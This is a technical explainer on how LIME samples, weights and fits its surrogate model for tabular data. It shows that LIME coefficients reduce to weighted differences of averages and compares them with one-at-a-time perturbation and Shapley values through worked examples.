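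Some features end up with fewer than four bins. If 80% of people in a financial dataset have no capital gains, all three quartiles are zero, and the package drops the duplicates. That leaves one bin for zero, with 80% of the data, and one for larger amounts, with 20%.

#### Drawing a copy

For every feature in every copy, the program then does three things:

1. It draws a bin at random, with probabilities equal to the bins' shares of the training data. With quartile bins, each has a chance of about one quarter.
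2. It draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. The curve's center and spread come from the training data in the bin.
3. It sets the keep indicator to 1 if the bin is the same as the instance's, and to 0 otherwise.

For a patient aged 44, the program might draw the bin 60–90. If the training patients in that bin have a mean age of 70 with a standard deviation of 8, the copy might be 67 years old, with a keep indicator of 0. If the program instead draws the patient's own bin, 30–45, the copy might be 36, and the keep indicator is 1 even though the age has changed by eight years.

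"Keeping" a numerical feature therefore means keeping its bin, not its value. A copy aged 46 would count as changed, even though 46 is much closer to 44 than 36 is. For a categorical feature, such as blood type, the program draws a category according to its frequency, and the keep indicator is 1 only if the category matches the instance's.

The first of the 5,000 rows is the instance itself, and the program draws the other 4,999. The instance does not affect the values in those rows. It only determines their keep indicators, which in turn determine their weights. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two instances in the same bins get the same sampling scheme. Apart from chance, LIME therefore treats a patient aged 31 and one aged 44 alike if their ages share a bin and their other features do too.

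Garreau and von Luxburg also note that the program draws each feature independently, so the copies lose the correlations in the training data. Within a bin, the bell curve can fit poorly when the data has many extreme values, as in finance. They suggest heavier-tailed distributions but knew of no version of LIME for tables that used them.

In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the same two researchers defend the approximate sampling. They argue that the distribution only needs to mimic the data, because the copies are meant to explore the model's outputs. Drawing the bins at random also ensures that some copies fall in each part of every feature's range. This helps if the user wants a broad view of the model, but it makes the sampling less local.

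#### The four-feature model

The model introduced earlier, which outputs 1 when A1 = 1 and A2 = A3, is small enough to list the copies. Its features are categories with two equally common values, so a copy of (1,0,0,1) keeps each feature with a chance of one half. Each of the 16 possible inputs therefore appears about 312 times among 5,000 copies. Here are five of them:

| Copy | Keep indicators | Model's output | Weight |
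|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (0,0,0,1) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| (1,1,0,0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

LIME makes both the second copy and the third, in which A2 and A3 both change and the output stays at 1. An explainer that changes one feature at a time would never make the third. A quarter of LIME's copies here change exactly one feature, so the two designs still share much of their data.

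### How many features change in each copy

This overlap disappears with more features and four bins each. For each feature, a copy has a one-in-four chance of landing in the instance's own bin, so with ten features it matches the instance's bins on 2.5 features on average and differs on 7.5.

The chance that exactly one of the ten features leaves its bin in a given copy is 10 × 0.75 × 0.25⁹, or about 0.00003. A run of 5,000 copies averages 0.14 such copies, so most runs contain none. The chance would be 14% with three features and 1.5% with five.

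Even when only one feature in a copy changes bin, more than one value differs from the original, because the program also redraws the other nine values within their bins.

Copies change so many features because of the default for tables, not because LIME perturbs features jointly. Suppose there are ten features. Under the 2016 rule, if every number of kept features from one to ten were equally likely, one copy in ten would change exactly one feature. With a coin toss for each feature, about one in a hundred would. For tables with quartile bins, about one in 35,000 does.

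The count also depends on how common the instance's values are. If 90% of the training data has the same value as the instance for a categorical feature, only about 10% of the copies change it. If a patient has a blood type found in 1% of the data, only about 50 of the 5,000 copies would keep it.

### How much the weights favor nearby copies

The copies in a table are mostly far from the instance, so only the weights can make the explanation local. With bins, the distance between a copy and the instance is the square root of the number of changed keep indicators. The documentation gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The code also takes the square root of the 2016 formula for the weight, which puts a factor of 2 in the denominator. For a copy in which m of d features have changed bins, the result is

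weight = exp(−m / (2 × 0.75² × d)) = exp(−(8/9) × m/d).

A copy's weight depends only on the fraction of its features that changed, m/d. If every bin has changed, the weight is exp(−8/9), or about 0.41, for any number of features. A typical copy, with three quarters of its bins changed, has a weight of 0.51.

For ten features with quartile bins, the numbers are as follows:

| Features in a different bin | Expected copies out of 5,000 | Weight of each copy |
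|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 292 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 730 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 1,251 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1,408 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 939 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 282 | 0.41 |

Copies with seven or more changed bins make up 78% of the total, and weighting reduces their share of the influence only to 73%. The average copy keeps 2.5 of the instance's bins, or 2.67 with weighting. The default explanation of a table row therefore describes how the model behaves across most of the range of the training data, with slightly more emphasis on the area around the instance.

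Published descriptions of the default width disagree. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives it as the square root of 0.75d, and *Explaining the Explainer* as 0.75d. For ten features, the three versions are:

| Description of the width | Width | Weight if every bin changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × √d (code and documentation) | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| 0.75d | 7.50 | 0.91 |

The code determines what users get, so 0.41 is the right figure. The discrepancy does not undermine the theory in Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, which applies to any positive width. A user can set a smaller width, which makes the weights fall faster but can make the explanation less stable.

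### Sampling without bins

If a user turns off binning, the program draws each numerical value from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. The draws therefore center on the training means, not on the instance.

If the mean age is 50 with a standard deviation of 15, a patient aged 80 is two standard deviations above the mean, and only about 2% of the copies would be 80 or older. The documented option `sample_around_instance` moves the center to the instance. Half the copies would then be older than 80, and 16% would be older than 95. The spread stays the same, so the copies are still not especially close to the patient. The option has no effect while the bins are on, so changing only this setting leaves the explanation the same.

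Without bins, the surrogate model uses the feature values themselves, measured in standard deviations, instead of keep indicators. The weights can also fall below 0.41, the minimum with bins. With ten numerical features and an instance at the mean of all of them, the average squared distance to a copy is 10, and a copy at that distance has a weight of 0.41. For an instance two standard deviations from the mean on every feature, the average squared distance is 50, which gives a weight of 0.012. The fit for an unusual instance therefore depends mainly on the few copies near it. If LIME samples around the instance instead of the mean, the average squared distance is 10 for every instance.

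For sparse tables, in which most entries are zero, the package automatically skips binning and changes only the nonzero entries. The package also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly over each feature's distribution than independent random draws do.

### Fitting the surrogate model

Once the program has the copies, the outputs and the weights, it chooses which features to include. For tables, the default limit is ten, so a table with ten or fewer columns keeps them all. The package does not use the Lasso unless the user asks for it. The default method depends on the limit:

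- If the limit is six or lower, the program uses forward selection. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit.
- If the limit is higher, the program fits a model with every feature and, when the bins are on, keeps those with the largest coefficients, ignoring their signs.

For images the default limit is 100,000, so in practice every patch stays in the model.

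With bins, leaving one feature out barely changes the coefficients of the others. The program draws the features independently, and the default weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the keep indicators remain nearly uncorrelated after weighting. The two selection methods therefore tend to agree when all features have four equal bins.

The last step is a ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero by penalizing the sum of their squares. With ten features and 5,000 copies, the default penalty shrinks each coefficient by about 0.2%, which is too little to matter. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model and could not distinguish the default results from those of a regression without a penalty. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 1,000, the coefficients shrank visibly. The penalty matters more when the kernel width is small, because the copies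 then have less total weight.

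## What does a LIME coefficient measure?

A LIME coefficient is the model's average output over the perturbed copies that keep a feature, minus its average output over the copies that change it. Both averages use the copies' weights, and the other features vary at random in both groups. If "age between 30 and 45" has a coefficient of 0.1, the model's output is 0.1 higher on average for copies in that age range than for copies outside it.

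An explainer that changes one feature at a time also measures the effect of each change, but always starting from the original instance. LIME averages the effect over many starting points, most of which already differ from the instance in other features.

The description is exact under four conditions:

- The program draws each feature independently of the others.
- A copy's weight is a product with one factor per feature.
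- The regression has no penalty and includes every feature.
- There are so many copies that chance plays no role.

LIME's default settings for tabular data meet the first two conditions. They also come close to meeting the other two when the table has ten columns or fewer.

### Deriving the difference of averages

For a given feature, let r be the total weight of the copies that keep it divided by the total weight of all copies. Let M₁ be the weighted average output over the copies that keep the feature, and M₀ the weighted average output over those that change it.

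With independent draws and product weights, the keep indicators of different features remain independent after weighting. They are therefore uncorrelated, and in a regression with uncorrelated predictors each coefficient is the same as if its predictor were the only one. That coefficient is the covariance of the predictor with the output, divided by the predictor's variance. The rest is arithmetic:

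1. The average output over all copies is rM₁ + (1 − r)M₀.
2. The average of the indicator times the output is rM₁, because the product is zero whenever a copy changes the feature.
3. The covariance is rM₁ − r × [rM₁ + (1 − r)M₀], which simplifies to r(1 − r)(M₁ − M₀).
4. The variance of a variable that is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise is r(1 − r).
5. Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves M₁ − M₀.

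Because the features are independent, the other features have the same weighted distribution in both groups. The LIME coefficient, M₁ − M₀, is therefore also the average effect of switching this one feature from "changed" to "kept" while the others stay as they are. LIME doesn't switch features one at a time, but one could compute the same average that way, by choosing a random setting for the other features, running the model with and without the switch, and averaging the differences over many settings.

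The same result exists in game theory, where a game assigns a worth to every coalition of players. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, use weighted least squares to approximate a game by a constant plus one number for each player who joins. If players join independently, each player's number equals the average amount that the player adds to a random coalition. If each also joins with probability one half, this number is the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. The players correspond to LIME's features, a coalition is the set of features kept, and its worth is the model's average output for that set.

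### The theorem for tables

Garreau and von Luxburg proved the corresponding result for LIME's default handling of tables, though in a form that hides the difference of averages. Their Theorem 1 covers numerical features with p bins each, a model with bounded outputs and an instance inside the range of the data that defines the bins. Without a penalty, and with enough copies, the coefficient of feature j is close to

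βⱼ = c⁻ᵈ × { −[pc / (pc − 1)] × E[πf] + [p²c² / (pc − 1)] × E[πzⱼf] },

where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) × exp(−1 / (2σ²)).

π is a copy's weight, f is the model's output on that copy, zⱼ indicates whether the copy keeps feature j, σ is the kernel width, and d is the number of features. E is the unweighted average over random copies.

The constant c is the average weight factor of one feature. The factor is 1 if the copy stays in the instance's bin, which has a chance of 1/p, and exp(−1 / (2σ²)) otherwise. The average weight of a whole copy is therefore cᵈ, and the weighted share of copies that keep a feature is r = 1/(pc). In terms of r, the first square bracket is 1/(1 − r) and the second is 1/(r(1 − r)). Dividing by cᵈ turns E[πf] into rM₁ + (1 − r)M₀, and E[πzⱼf] into rM₁. The theorem then becomes

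βⱼ = [M₁ − rM₁ − (1 − r)M₀] / (1 − r) = M₁ − M₀.

Garreau and von Luxburg also compared the formula with the software's output, with the penalty included. For linear models and Gaussian kernels with 10 and 20 features, the results of 100 runs clustered around the predicted values. Their appendix extends the theorem to any weight of product form.

### From a wide kernel to a narrow one

The kernel width affects a feature's coefficient only through r, which determines how the other features are set while LIME measures that feature's effect.

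With a very wide kernel, every copy has the same weight and r is just the chance of drawing the instance's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for this case is

βⱼ = [p / (p − 1)] × (average output with feature j in the instance's bin − average output over all copies).

The factor p/(p − 1), which is 4/3 for four bins, undoes the same shrinkage that affects single-swap effects. The shrinkage occurs because the overall average includes the copies that keep the feature.

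LIME's default for tables is close to this limit. With ten features and quartile bins, r is 0.267, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

With a very narrow kernel, r approaches 1 and the other features almost always keep their bins, so the coefficient becomes the effect of changing feature j alone. For yes/no features and image patches, the coefficient is f(x) minus the output on the copy with only that feature changed. For a categorical feature, it is the single-swap effect divided by 1 − p(own), where p(own) is the share of the data with the instance's value. For a binned feature, the coefficient only approximates the effect of changing that feature alone, because LIME still redraws the other features' values within their bins.

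In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) examined the same two limits for copies that keep or remove each feature with equal chance. A wide kernel gave the Banzhaf index, and a narrow one gave "leave-one-out", the effect of removing a single feature. They checked the second limit numerically but did not prove it, because the weights they studied are not a product and the general formula is hard to derive. For product weights, setting r to 1 in the difference of averages proves the second limit.

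They also concluded that LIME's default settings nearly reproduce the Banzhaf index with 10 to 25 features. This conclusion needs adjusting for tables with quartile bins, where each feature in a perturbed copy keeps its original bin with probability one quarter. As the kernel widens, the coefficients therefore approach Marichal and Mathonet's weighted index with a joining probability of one quarter, which can differ from the Banzhaf index when features interact.

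### The four-feature model

The four-feature model outputs 1 only when A1 = 1 and A2 = A3. Its LIME coefficients at (1,0,0,1) follow directly from the two groups of copies.

If a copy keeps A1, the output is 1 whenever A2 = A3, which happens when the copy keeps both or changes both. The weighted chance of this is r² + (1 − r)². If the copy changes A1, the output is always 0, so the coefficient of A1 is r² + (1 − r)².

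If a copy keeps A2, the output is 1 when it also keeps A1 and A3, which happens with probability r². If it changes A2, the output is 1 when it keeps A1 and changes A3, which happens with probability r(1 − r). The coefficient of A2 is the difference, r(2r − 1), and A3 has the same coefficient by symmetry. The coefficient of A4 is 0.

With the default kernel, r is about 0.555 and the coefficients of A1 to A4 are 0.506, 0.061, 0.061 and 0. With a flat kernel, r is 0.5 and the coefficients are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. A LIME user would conclude that A1 matters and A2 and A3 barely do, whereas EXPLAIN gave all three the same effect.

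Both results are correct averages. Changing A2 in the original instance breaks the condition A2 = A3 and reduces the output to 0. But in almost half of LIME's copies, A3 has already changed, and the same change to A2 makes the two equal again, so the opposite effects nearly cancel.

Marichal and Mathonet show that averaging the index over all joining probabilities from 0 to 1, with the same probability for every player, gives the Shapley value. The average of r² + (1 − r)² over that range is 2/3, and the average of r(2r − 1) is 1/6. If removing a feature means switching it to its other value, the Shapley values at this instance are therefore 2/3 for A1, 1/6 each for A2 and A3, and 0 for A4. LIME evaluates the same expressions at a single r, determined by the kernel width and the sampling.

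### Why narrow kernels give zeros in practice

Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients approach zero as the kernel width does. This conflicts with the narrow limit above and with the paper's own result that, for a linear model, the coefficients given by the formula do not depend on the width. As the width shrinks, pc approaches 1 and both terms of Theorem 1 grow without bound, but their difference converges to the effect of changing one feature.

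The ridge penalty accounts for the zeros that users see. With uncorrelated indicators, a penalty of λ multiplies each coefficient by

T / (T + λ), where T = (total weight of all copies) × r(1 − r).

T measures how much evidence the weighted copies provide about the feature. As the kernel narrows, the copies that change the feature lose nearly all their weight, so T goes to zero while λ stays at 1. The penalty then outweighs the data, and the regression sets the coefficients close to zero.

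The following figures are for (1,0,0,1) with 5,000 copies, supposing that each of the 16 possible inputs appears equally often.

| Kernel width | r | A1, no penalty | A2 and A3, no penalty | A1, default penalty | A2 and A3, default penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1.5 (default) | 0.555 | 0.506 | 0.061 | 0.505 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.671 | 0.776 | 0.659 |
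| 0.3 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.545 | 0.543 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Without the penalty, A2 and A3 catch up with A1 as the kernel narrows. With the penalty, they catch up only until the width reaches about 0.3, where the penalty begins to dominate.

The order of the limits matters because the coefficients go to zero if the kernel narrows while the number of copies stays fixed, whereas the penalty's influence disappears if the number of copies grows while the kernel width stays fixed. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves the second result for linear models without bins, showing that LIME with the default penalty of 1 recovers the model's coefficients exactly in the large-sample limit.

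On tables with more features, the narrow-kernel limit can't be reached in practice. With ten features and quartile bins, a kernel width of about 0.39 would bring r to 0.9. But the 4,999 random copies would then have an expected total weight of only 0.014, and the penalty would shrink the coefficients to roughly a thousandth of their size. Removing the penalty would not help much, because a run of 5,000 copies usually contains none in which exactly one feature leaves its bin.

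Published experiments are consistent with this account. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on a table of wines, with binning turned off. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero and nearly all the weight was on the instance itself. Garreau and von Luxburg's plots of coefficients falling to zero come from runs with the default penalty.

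In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute near-zero explanations of images to the same imbalance. They assume a distance that counts hidden patches, so for an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a copy with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The package's default for images, cosine distance, gives such a copy a weight of 0.50, so the calculation does not apply to the default. It does apply if a user keeps the width of 0.25 but switches to a distance that counts hidden patches.

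They fix this by building the weights into the sampling. The program keeps each patch with probability r and gives all copies the same weight. Tan and colleagues prove that this version converges to the same explanation as LIME. It also makes the difference of averages easier to picture, because r is now the actual chance of keeping a feature and both averages are unweighted.

### Unused features and additive models

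Several of Garreau and von Luxburg's results for particular kinds of model follow quickly from the difference of averages.

If the model ignores a feature, keeping or changing that feature doesn't affect the average output, so its coefficient is zero, however complicated the rest of the model is. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a model on wine data but withheld the last six features from it, and LIME's coefficients for those six were zero apart from sampling noise. Marichal and Mathonet prove the equivalent result for "null players", who add nothing to any coalition.

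If a model is the sum of two others, each of its LIME coefficients is the sum of the corresponding coefficients for those two models. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, such as a risk score that adds points for age, weight and blood pressure. For such a model, each LIME coefficient depends only on its own feature's function. When LIME compares copies that keep the patient's age bin with copies that change it, the points for weight and blood pressure have the same average in both groups and cancel. The age coefficient is therefore the average number of age points in the patient's own bin minus the average over the other bins.

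The kernel width does not appear in this result because all the other bins of a feature have the same weight factor, so the weighting cannot shift the balance among them. If changing the width moves the coefficients by more than chance and the penalty can explain, the model cannot be additive. Changing the width is therefore an easy way to check for interactions.

### Linear models

For a linear model, the coefficient is the model's slope for the feature multiplied by a difference between bin means. This difference is the mean of the sampled values in the instance's bin minus the average of the means in the other bins.

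Take the 44-year-old patient from the earlier example, with age bins of 18–30, 30–45, 45–60 and 60–90, and suppose the mean ages of the copies in these bins are 25, 38, 52 and 70. If the model's risk score rises by 0.01 per year, the coefficient for "age between 30 and 45" is

0.01 × [38 − (25 + 52 + 70) / 3] = 0.01 × (38 − 49) = −0.11.

The coefficient is −0.11 even though the score rises with age, because copies in the other bins are on average 11 years older. A reader could wrongly take the negative sign to mean that the score falls as the patient ages.

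The patient's exact age does not affect the LIME coefficient. The single-swap effect, which compares the patient's age of 44 with the overall mean of 46.25, is about −0.02. The LIME coefficient is five times as large, mainly because it reflects the bin's mean age of 38 rather than the patient's 44.

Each feature's coefficient is proportional to its slope, but each feature has its own multiplier, which depends on the bins and can be negative. The multiplier can also be zero when the feature's value falls in a central bin, so an important feature can drop out of the explanation.

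Garreau and von Luxburg earlier showed proportionality in *Explaining the Explainer* for a variant of LIME that weights copies by their actual distance from the instance rather than by bin. The squared distance is a sum over features, so the weight is still a product and the difference of averages applies. In this variant, the multiplier depends on the kernel width, because copies with values close to the instance's get more weight than others in the same bin.

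### The coefficients need not add up to the prediction

Adding all the coefficients to the surrogate model's intercept gives the surrogate's prediction for the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg show that this prediction cannot always equal f(x), because every instance in the same set of bins gets the same surrogate, while the model's output varies within those bins.

The gap is large even for the four-feature model, which has no variation within bins. With the default kernel and no penalty, the coefficients at (1,0,0,1) sum to 0.63 and the intercept is −0.07, so the surrogate predicts 0.56 where the model outputs 1. In the narrow limit, the three nonzero coefficients are each 1 and sum to 3, although the model's output can never exceed 1. Neither a LIME coefficient nor a single-swap effect is a share of the prediction. Shapley values, by contrast, sum to the difference between the prediction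 and the output when all features are removed.

### Credit for behavior far from the instance

A coefficient averages over settings of the other features, so a feature can receive credit for something the model does in a distant region. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a tree model that is flat except for one bump.

Suppose a model has two features, each divided into four equal bins, and outputs 1 when both features are in bin 3 and 0 otherwise. The instance has its first feature in bin 3 and its second in bin 1, so the output is 0. Changing only the first feature never changes the output, so that feature's single-swap effect is zero.

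With the default kernel, LIME gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.22 because some copies keep it in bin 3 while the second feature also lands in bin 3, and those copies reach the bump. The second feature gets −0.11 because moving it out of bin 1 sometimes raises the output.

Garreau and von Luxburg regard the positive coefficient as an undesirable artifact because the model is flat all around the instance. They add that such alignments become rarer with more features. The coefficient still accurately indicates whether a value in bin 3 tends to go with a higher output across the range of the data, but it misleads a reader who expects it to describe the model near the instance.

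### Coefficients without bins

If a user turns the bins off, there are no longer two groups to compare, but the coefficient is still a weighted covariance divided by a variance. When the copies are normally distributed and the model is smooth, this ratio equals the model's average slope over the weighted copies.

By default, LIME centers its draws on the training means, so these copies can be far from the instance. Weighting moves their center only part of the way toward the instance, 15% of the way with ten features and the default width. For a patient aged 80 in a dataset with a mean age of 50, the slope for age is therefore an average over copies centered on an age of about 54.5.

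*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a formula for the coefficients when copies are drawn around the instance. If the features are independent and all have the same variance v, each coefficient is the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by v + λ, where λ is the penalty in a loss averaged over the copies. Drawing the copies closer to the instance makes v smaller, so with a fixed λ the coefficients again go to zero.

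Gaudel and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing copies close to the instance, weighting them equally and leaving out the penalty. As the spread of the copies shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's slopes at the instance. This doesn't help with a random forest, because its output is a series of flat steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere. In that case, Gaudel and colleagues advise a wider spread or a rule-based explanation.

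### Where the identity breaks down

#### Dependent sampling

If copies that keep one feature also tend to keep others, the raw difference of averages mixes their effects. This happens with LIME's 2016 sampling rule because it draws the number of patches to keep uniformly at random, so a copy that keeps one patch is more likely to keep many others. Before weighting, the correlation between whether one patch is kept and whether another is kept is about one third.

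Suppose an image model ignores one patch and adds 0.1 for each of ten others. Copies that keep the ignored patch have an average output about 0.33 higher than copies that hide it, because they also keep more of the useful patches. A regression on all the patches separates these effects and gives the ignored patch a coefficient of zero. In such a design, the coefficient no longer equals the difference in average output between copies that keep a patch and copies that hide it.

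#### Other distances and weights

Whether the weight is a product over features depends on the distance as well as the kernel. The package's code for tables, also available on Hugging Face, lets the user choose the distance. The square of the default distance is m, the number of changed bins, so the weight has one factor per feature. The Manhattan distance is itself m, so its square is m² and the weight is no longer a product. With ten features and the default width, a perturbed copy with seven changed bins would then have a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.54.

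The weights that LIME computes from cosine distance for images are not a product either, but with many patches the difference of averages is still a good description of the coefficient. With 50 patches, the weighted share of copies that keep a given patch is about 0.52, and the weighting creates a correlation of only about −0.001 between two patches. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) covers the text version, whose weights depend on the number of deleted words and are also not a product.

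By design, the identity does not hold for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression without a penalty, but gives the most weight to copies that keep almost all features or almost none. These weights are not a product of per-feature weights, and the resulting coefficients are Shapley values.

#### Strong penalties

A strong penalty shrinks the coefficients unevenly. The factor T/(T + λ) depends on r(1 − r), which is largest when a feature is kept and changed equally often across the copies. With 5,000 equally weighted copies, the default penalty of 1 shrinks a categorical feature's coefficient by 0.1% if half of the data shares its value and by 2% if only 1% does. A penalty of 1,000 would leave 56% of the first coefficient and 5% of the second, so a rare value with a large effect could rank below a common one with a small effect.

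## What is missed when features act together?

Changing one feature at a time misses every effect that appears only when several features change. LIME perturbs features jointly, which captures some of these effects but loses others in averaging. Shapley values capture more of them but require more computation. Like any method that gives one number per feature, they don't show which features act together.

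### When no single change matters

The four-feature model outputs 1 when A1 = 1 and A2 = A3, and 0 otherwise. At (0,0,1,0) both conditions fail, and changing a single feature can fix at most one of them, so the output stays 0. EXPLAIN therefore gives all four features an effect of zero, as it would for a model that ignored its input.

Igor Kononenko, who co-developed the 2008 method, helped to publicize this weakness. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) calls the one-at-a-time approach myopic and gives an even simpler example, the expression "a or b" when both a and b are true. Hiding either one leaves the result true because of the other, so each looks irrelevant, although together they fully determine the result.

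Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, the two single-swap effects are zero. This is correct in that the applicant could lose either one and still be approved, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores income and guarantors.

In an additive model, the single-swap effects add up to f(x) minus the model's average output, so a mismatch means the model contains an interaction. At (0,0,1,0), the effects add up to 0, but the output is 0.25 below average. A mismatch does not show which features interact, and the two values can match by coincidence even when the model contains interactions.

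### What joint perturbation repairs

In the "or" case, LIME gives both features credit. Copies that keep a always give 1, while copies that change a give 1 only if they keep b, which happens half the time when true and false are equally common. If all copies also have the same weight (a flat kernel), the coefficients of a and b are therefore both 0.5. With the default kernel, both are 0.39, and they fall toward the single-swap result of zero as the kernel narrows.

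LIME also gives a useful result at (0,0,1,0). With the default kernel, the coefficients of A1 to A4 are −0.494, −0.049, −0.049 and 0. A1 has a large negative coefficient because the model outputs 0 for every copy that keeps A1 = 0 and 1 for about half of the copies that change it.

A2 and A3 still get coefficients close to zero, and with a flat kernel the coefficients are exactly zero. As at (1,0,0,1), changing A2 has opposite effects depending on whether the copy keeps A3, and these effects cancel completely when all copies have equal weight. More copies would not help, because a rule that depends on whether A2 and A3 are equal gives neither feature an average effect.

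Neither design is better for every interaction. In a model that outputs 1 whenever A2 = A3, changing one feature at a time always shows that both matter, while LIME with a flat kernel gives both a weight of zero. In the "or" case, LIME shows that both features matter, while changing one at a time gives both zero.

### How much of the input space each design explores

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on its uncertain inputs. Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains that argument with a cube.

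The starting point is the center of a cube with sides of length 1, and each input can move half a unit in either direction. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. All the points lie within the sphere that just touches the faces. In three dimensions this sphere fills about half of the cube, but in ten dimensions its equivalent fills only 0.25%. The points all lie on the lines through the center that run parallel to the cube's edges, so they do not fill even the sphere.

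In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. An analyst who changes one input at a time will never find that combination.

Random joint copies also leave most of the space unexplored. Ten features with four bins each have 1,048,576 combinations. Changing one feature at a time reaches 31 of them, and 5,000 LIME copies reach fewer than 0.5%. If an explosion required particular bins in five features, about five of the 5,000 copies would land there. If it required particular bins in all ten, almost certainly none would. Random copies are useful mainly because they come from all parts of the space, so their averages are good estimates of averages over the whole space.

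The argument is also weaker for a local explanation than for a sensitivity analysis, which is meant to cover the full range of the inputs. Someone who wants to know what happens if only their debt changes does not need the corners of the cube, where several inputs change at once. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that changing one input at a time is appealing because any change in the output must then come from that input.

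### Averaging over all subsets

Štrumbelj and Kononenko respond to the "or" problem by measuring each feature's effect in the presence of every possible subset of the other features. Write v(S) for the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the program redraws the rest. The contribution of feature i is its Shapley value,

Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

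The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, where |S| is the number of features in S and d is the number of features overall. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in average output when the value of feature i becomes known in addition to the values of the features in S. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each set of one or two features, and 1/4 for the set of three.

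Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that dividing up interactions gives the same numbers. They calculate what each group of features adds beyond what its smaller subgroups contribute, then split that amount equally among the group's members because the interaction would not exist without every one of them.

For the four-feature model, with both values of every feature equally common, the groups contribute:

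| Group | At (1,0,0,1) | At (0,0,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 alone | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A2 and A3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Any other group | 0 | 0 |

At (0,0,1,0), knowing that A1 = 0 lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0, and so does knowing that A2 and A3 differ. Either fact alone is sufficient. The expected output cannot fall by 0.25 twice, so the group of three gets +0.25 as a correction. A1's Shapley value is −1/4 + 1/12 = −1/6, and A2 and A3 each get −1/8 + 1/12 = −1/24.

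In the "or" case, knowing either value raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and knowing both raises it no further. Each feature contributes 1/4 alone and the pair contributes −1/4, so splitting the pair's contribution equally leaves each feature with 1/8.

| Method | (1,0,0,1) | (0,0,1,0) | "a or b", both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, flat kernel | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
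| LIME, default kernel | 0.506, 0.061, 0.061, 0 | −0.494, −0.049, −0.049, 0 | 0.39, 0.39 |
| Shapley value | 1/3, 5/24, 5/24, 0 | −1/6, −1/24, −1/24, 0 | 1/8, 1/8 |

Only the Shapley values both are nonzero for every relevant feature in all three cases and add up to the difference between the output and its average. In these examples, each Shapley value is half the average of LIME's coefficients over all kernels from flat to very narrow, because a redraw returns the old value half the time. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 given earlier for (1,0,0,1) differ because they assume that removing a feature always switches it to its other value.

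The case for Shapley values rests partly on a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953. No other way of sharing out the total satisfies all four of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two features with the same effect in every subset get equal shares.
- A feature that never has an effect gets nothing.
- The shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each.

### What the averaging costs

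An exact calculation needs all 2^d subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko use random samples instead. To estimate the contribution of one feature, the program repeats these steps:

1. It draws a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. It makes a copy of y in which every feature that comes before the chosen one has the instance's value.
3. It makes a second copy that also has the instance's value for the chosen feature.
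4. It runs the model on both copies and records the difference.

The average of the differences approaches the Shapley value. Each pair of copies differs in only one feature, as in the older family of methods, but the starting point varies from pair to pair.

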